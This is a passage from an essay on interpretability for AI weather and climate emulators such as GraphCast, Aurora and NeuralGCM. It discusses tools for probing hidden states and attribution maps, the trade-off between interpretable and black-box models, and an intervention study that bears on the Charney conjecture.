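In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. According to O'Loughlin and colleagues, her main objection is that many explanation methods summarise how predictions vary with the inputs without describing what the model computes. *Artificial Intelligence for Prediction of Climate Extremes* (2023) cites Rudin and encourages forecasters of extreme events to commit to interpretable models.

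The data sets that Krishna and colleagues used support her case. On the defendant data, a logistic regression, which is a weighted sum that anyone can inspect, was as accurate as the neural network (84%). On the loan data, it was more accurate (74% against 70%). The regression could have replaced the network in both cases, which would have removed the need to choose between conflicting explanations of the network.

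Global weather is a much harder problem. The network for defendants had only seven inputs, whereas GraphCast has hundreds of millions. Mengaldo, in *Explain the Black Box for the Sake of Science* (2025), notes that readable models may give more faithful explanations but may perform worse on complex tasks, and that researchers still debate this trade-off. Forecasters already use AIFS every day, so they need to know its faults now, even if someone builds an equally good readable emulator next year. *WP-MIP* (2026), which describes a comparison of AI, hybrid and physics-based weather models, notes that regulators are beginning to require explainability in operational forecasting.

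Scientists have a stronger reason to want readable models for climate than for weather. A weather service can compare thousands of forecasts with what happened, so it can learn a good deal about an emulator's reliability without understanding how it works. Scientists can't yet check a climate projection for 2080 this way, and several emulators reproduced past warming for the wrong reasons. Hybrids such as NeuralGCM are a sensible compromise, since scientists can read at least part of them.

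### Tools for exploring an emulator

Some researchers are building software that lets meteorologists themselves investigate emulators that are already in use. *Mechanistic Interpretability Tool for AI Weather Models*, by Tempest, Beylich and Craig, describes a tool for examining GraphCast's hidden states. Even the small version of GraphCast produces 84 million hidden numbers in a single six-hour forecast, too many to inspect without such software.

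The user draws a circle around a feature on a weather map, such as a low-pressure trough. The tool finds which of the 512 numbers at each node are most active inside the circle and maps them for the whole globe. It also calculates the principal components within the circle and shows where else similar hidden states occur.

The developers tried the method on a trough over North America in March 2016. The first principal component was negative to the west of the trough and positive to the east, and the same pattern appeared at other troughs around the northern hemisphere. In a second case, they selected a circle around the Sahel and found a component that closely followed humidity, reaching farther north over Nigeria in June than in December. Humidity is one of GraphCast's inputs, so this mainly shows that the information is still present inside the model. One of the numbers that contributed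 to both patterns was also strongly active over Africa for no apparent reason.

The tool makes it easy to find patterns, including accidental ones. When the developers searched for hidden states similar to those in the North American trough, they saw nothing they could interpret, so they moved the circle and a wave pattern appeared. Exploring this way is normal, but a user who tries enough circles will eventually find a match that looks meaningful by chance. The developers therefore present the tool as a source of hypotheses for later quantitative tests. They invite feedback from scientists but report no trial with users.

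In *GeoXplain*, Koprolin, Trentini and colleagues (2026) offer a similar tool for attribution maps of Aurora. They describe how a scientist might investigate a humidity forecast for Zurich. Integrated gradients mark warm air to the southeast, and a method based on random masking marks similar areas. For longer forecasts, the marked areas move upwind towards France and Spain. They rightly say that these patterns do not establish a physical mechanism. They checked that the contributions nearly always add up to within about 1% and that the patterns disappear when Aurora's weights are random, but left trials with weather and climate scientists to future work.

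Researchers would learn little about either tool from ratings alone. They could train an emulator with a deliberate fault, such as a dependence on one irrelevant town, and count how many meteorologists find the fault with and without each tool.

### Disagreement as a start for new research

Mengaldo proposes comparing the data that an emulator relies on, which he calls the "machine view", with what experts consider important. A match supports trust in the emulator. He also sees a use for mismatches, which give scientists hypotheses to investigate, because an emulator that forecasts better than existing methods may have learned something that scientists do not know.

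His proposal requires the explanation to be accurate, reproducible and understandable to experts. He also assumes that the emulator has learned causes and not just correlations. This assumption is the weakest part of the proposal, because an emulator that had learned a coincidence would also produce unexpected explanations. In the ICON case, disagreement with experts led to a better network, but there the experts were right.

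Mengaldo illustrates the idea with a thought experiment about predicting heatwaves in Indochina. In it, the network relies mostly on rising temperatures over the previous two days and partly on air pressure and water vapour, which meteorologists already knew to be warning signs. He also mentions that Go players improved after studying the program AlphaGo. But they learned from its moves rather than from an explanation of its network, so the example supports studying an emulator's predictions more than studying how it works.

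*An AI-Based OSSE Framework to Evaluate Learned Physical Consistency* (2026) investigated whether emulators could help decide where to place new weather satellites and instruments. The researchers gave four emulators perfect values for one quantity, such as temperature, partway through a 60-day forecast and checked whether the other quantities improved. Geostrophic balance makes such improvements plausible away from the equator, but the balance breaks down in the tropics, where scientists assumed for decades that these corrections mostly failed.

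In two of the four emulators, both general-purpose "foundation" models, the corrections spread sensibly to other quantities even in the tropics. The researchers think this confirms the Charney conjecture, a 1969 prediction that had fallen out of favour. The result, which came from an intervention rather than an attribution map, brought an old scientific question back into discussion.

"Confirmation" is too strong a word, because the experiment shows only how two emulators respond, and the other two behaved differently. Emulators trained on a reanalysis may also have learned the link between tropical wind and temperature from the forecast model used to produce the reanalysis. Repeating the experiment with several independent physics-based models, and then with real tropical observations, would test the conjecture about the atmosphere.
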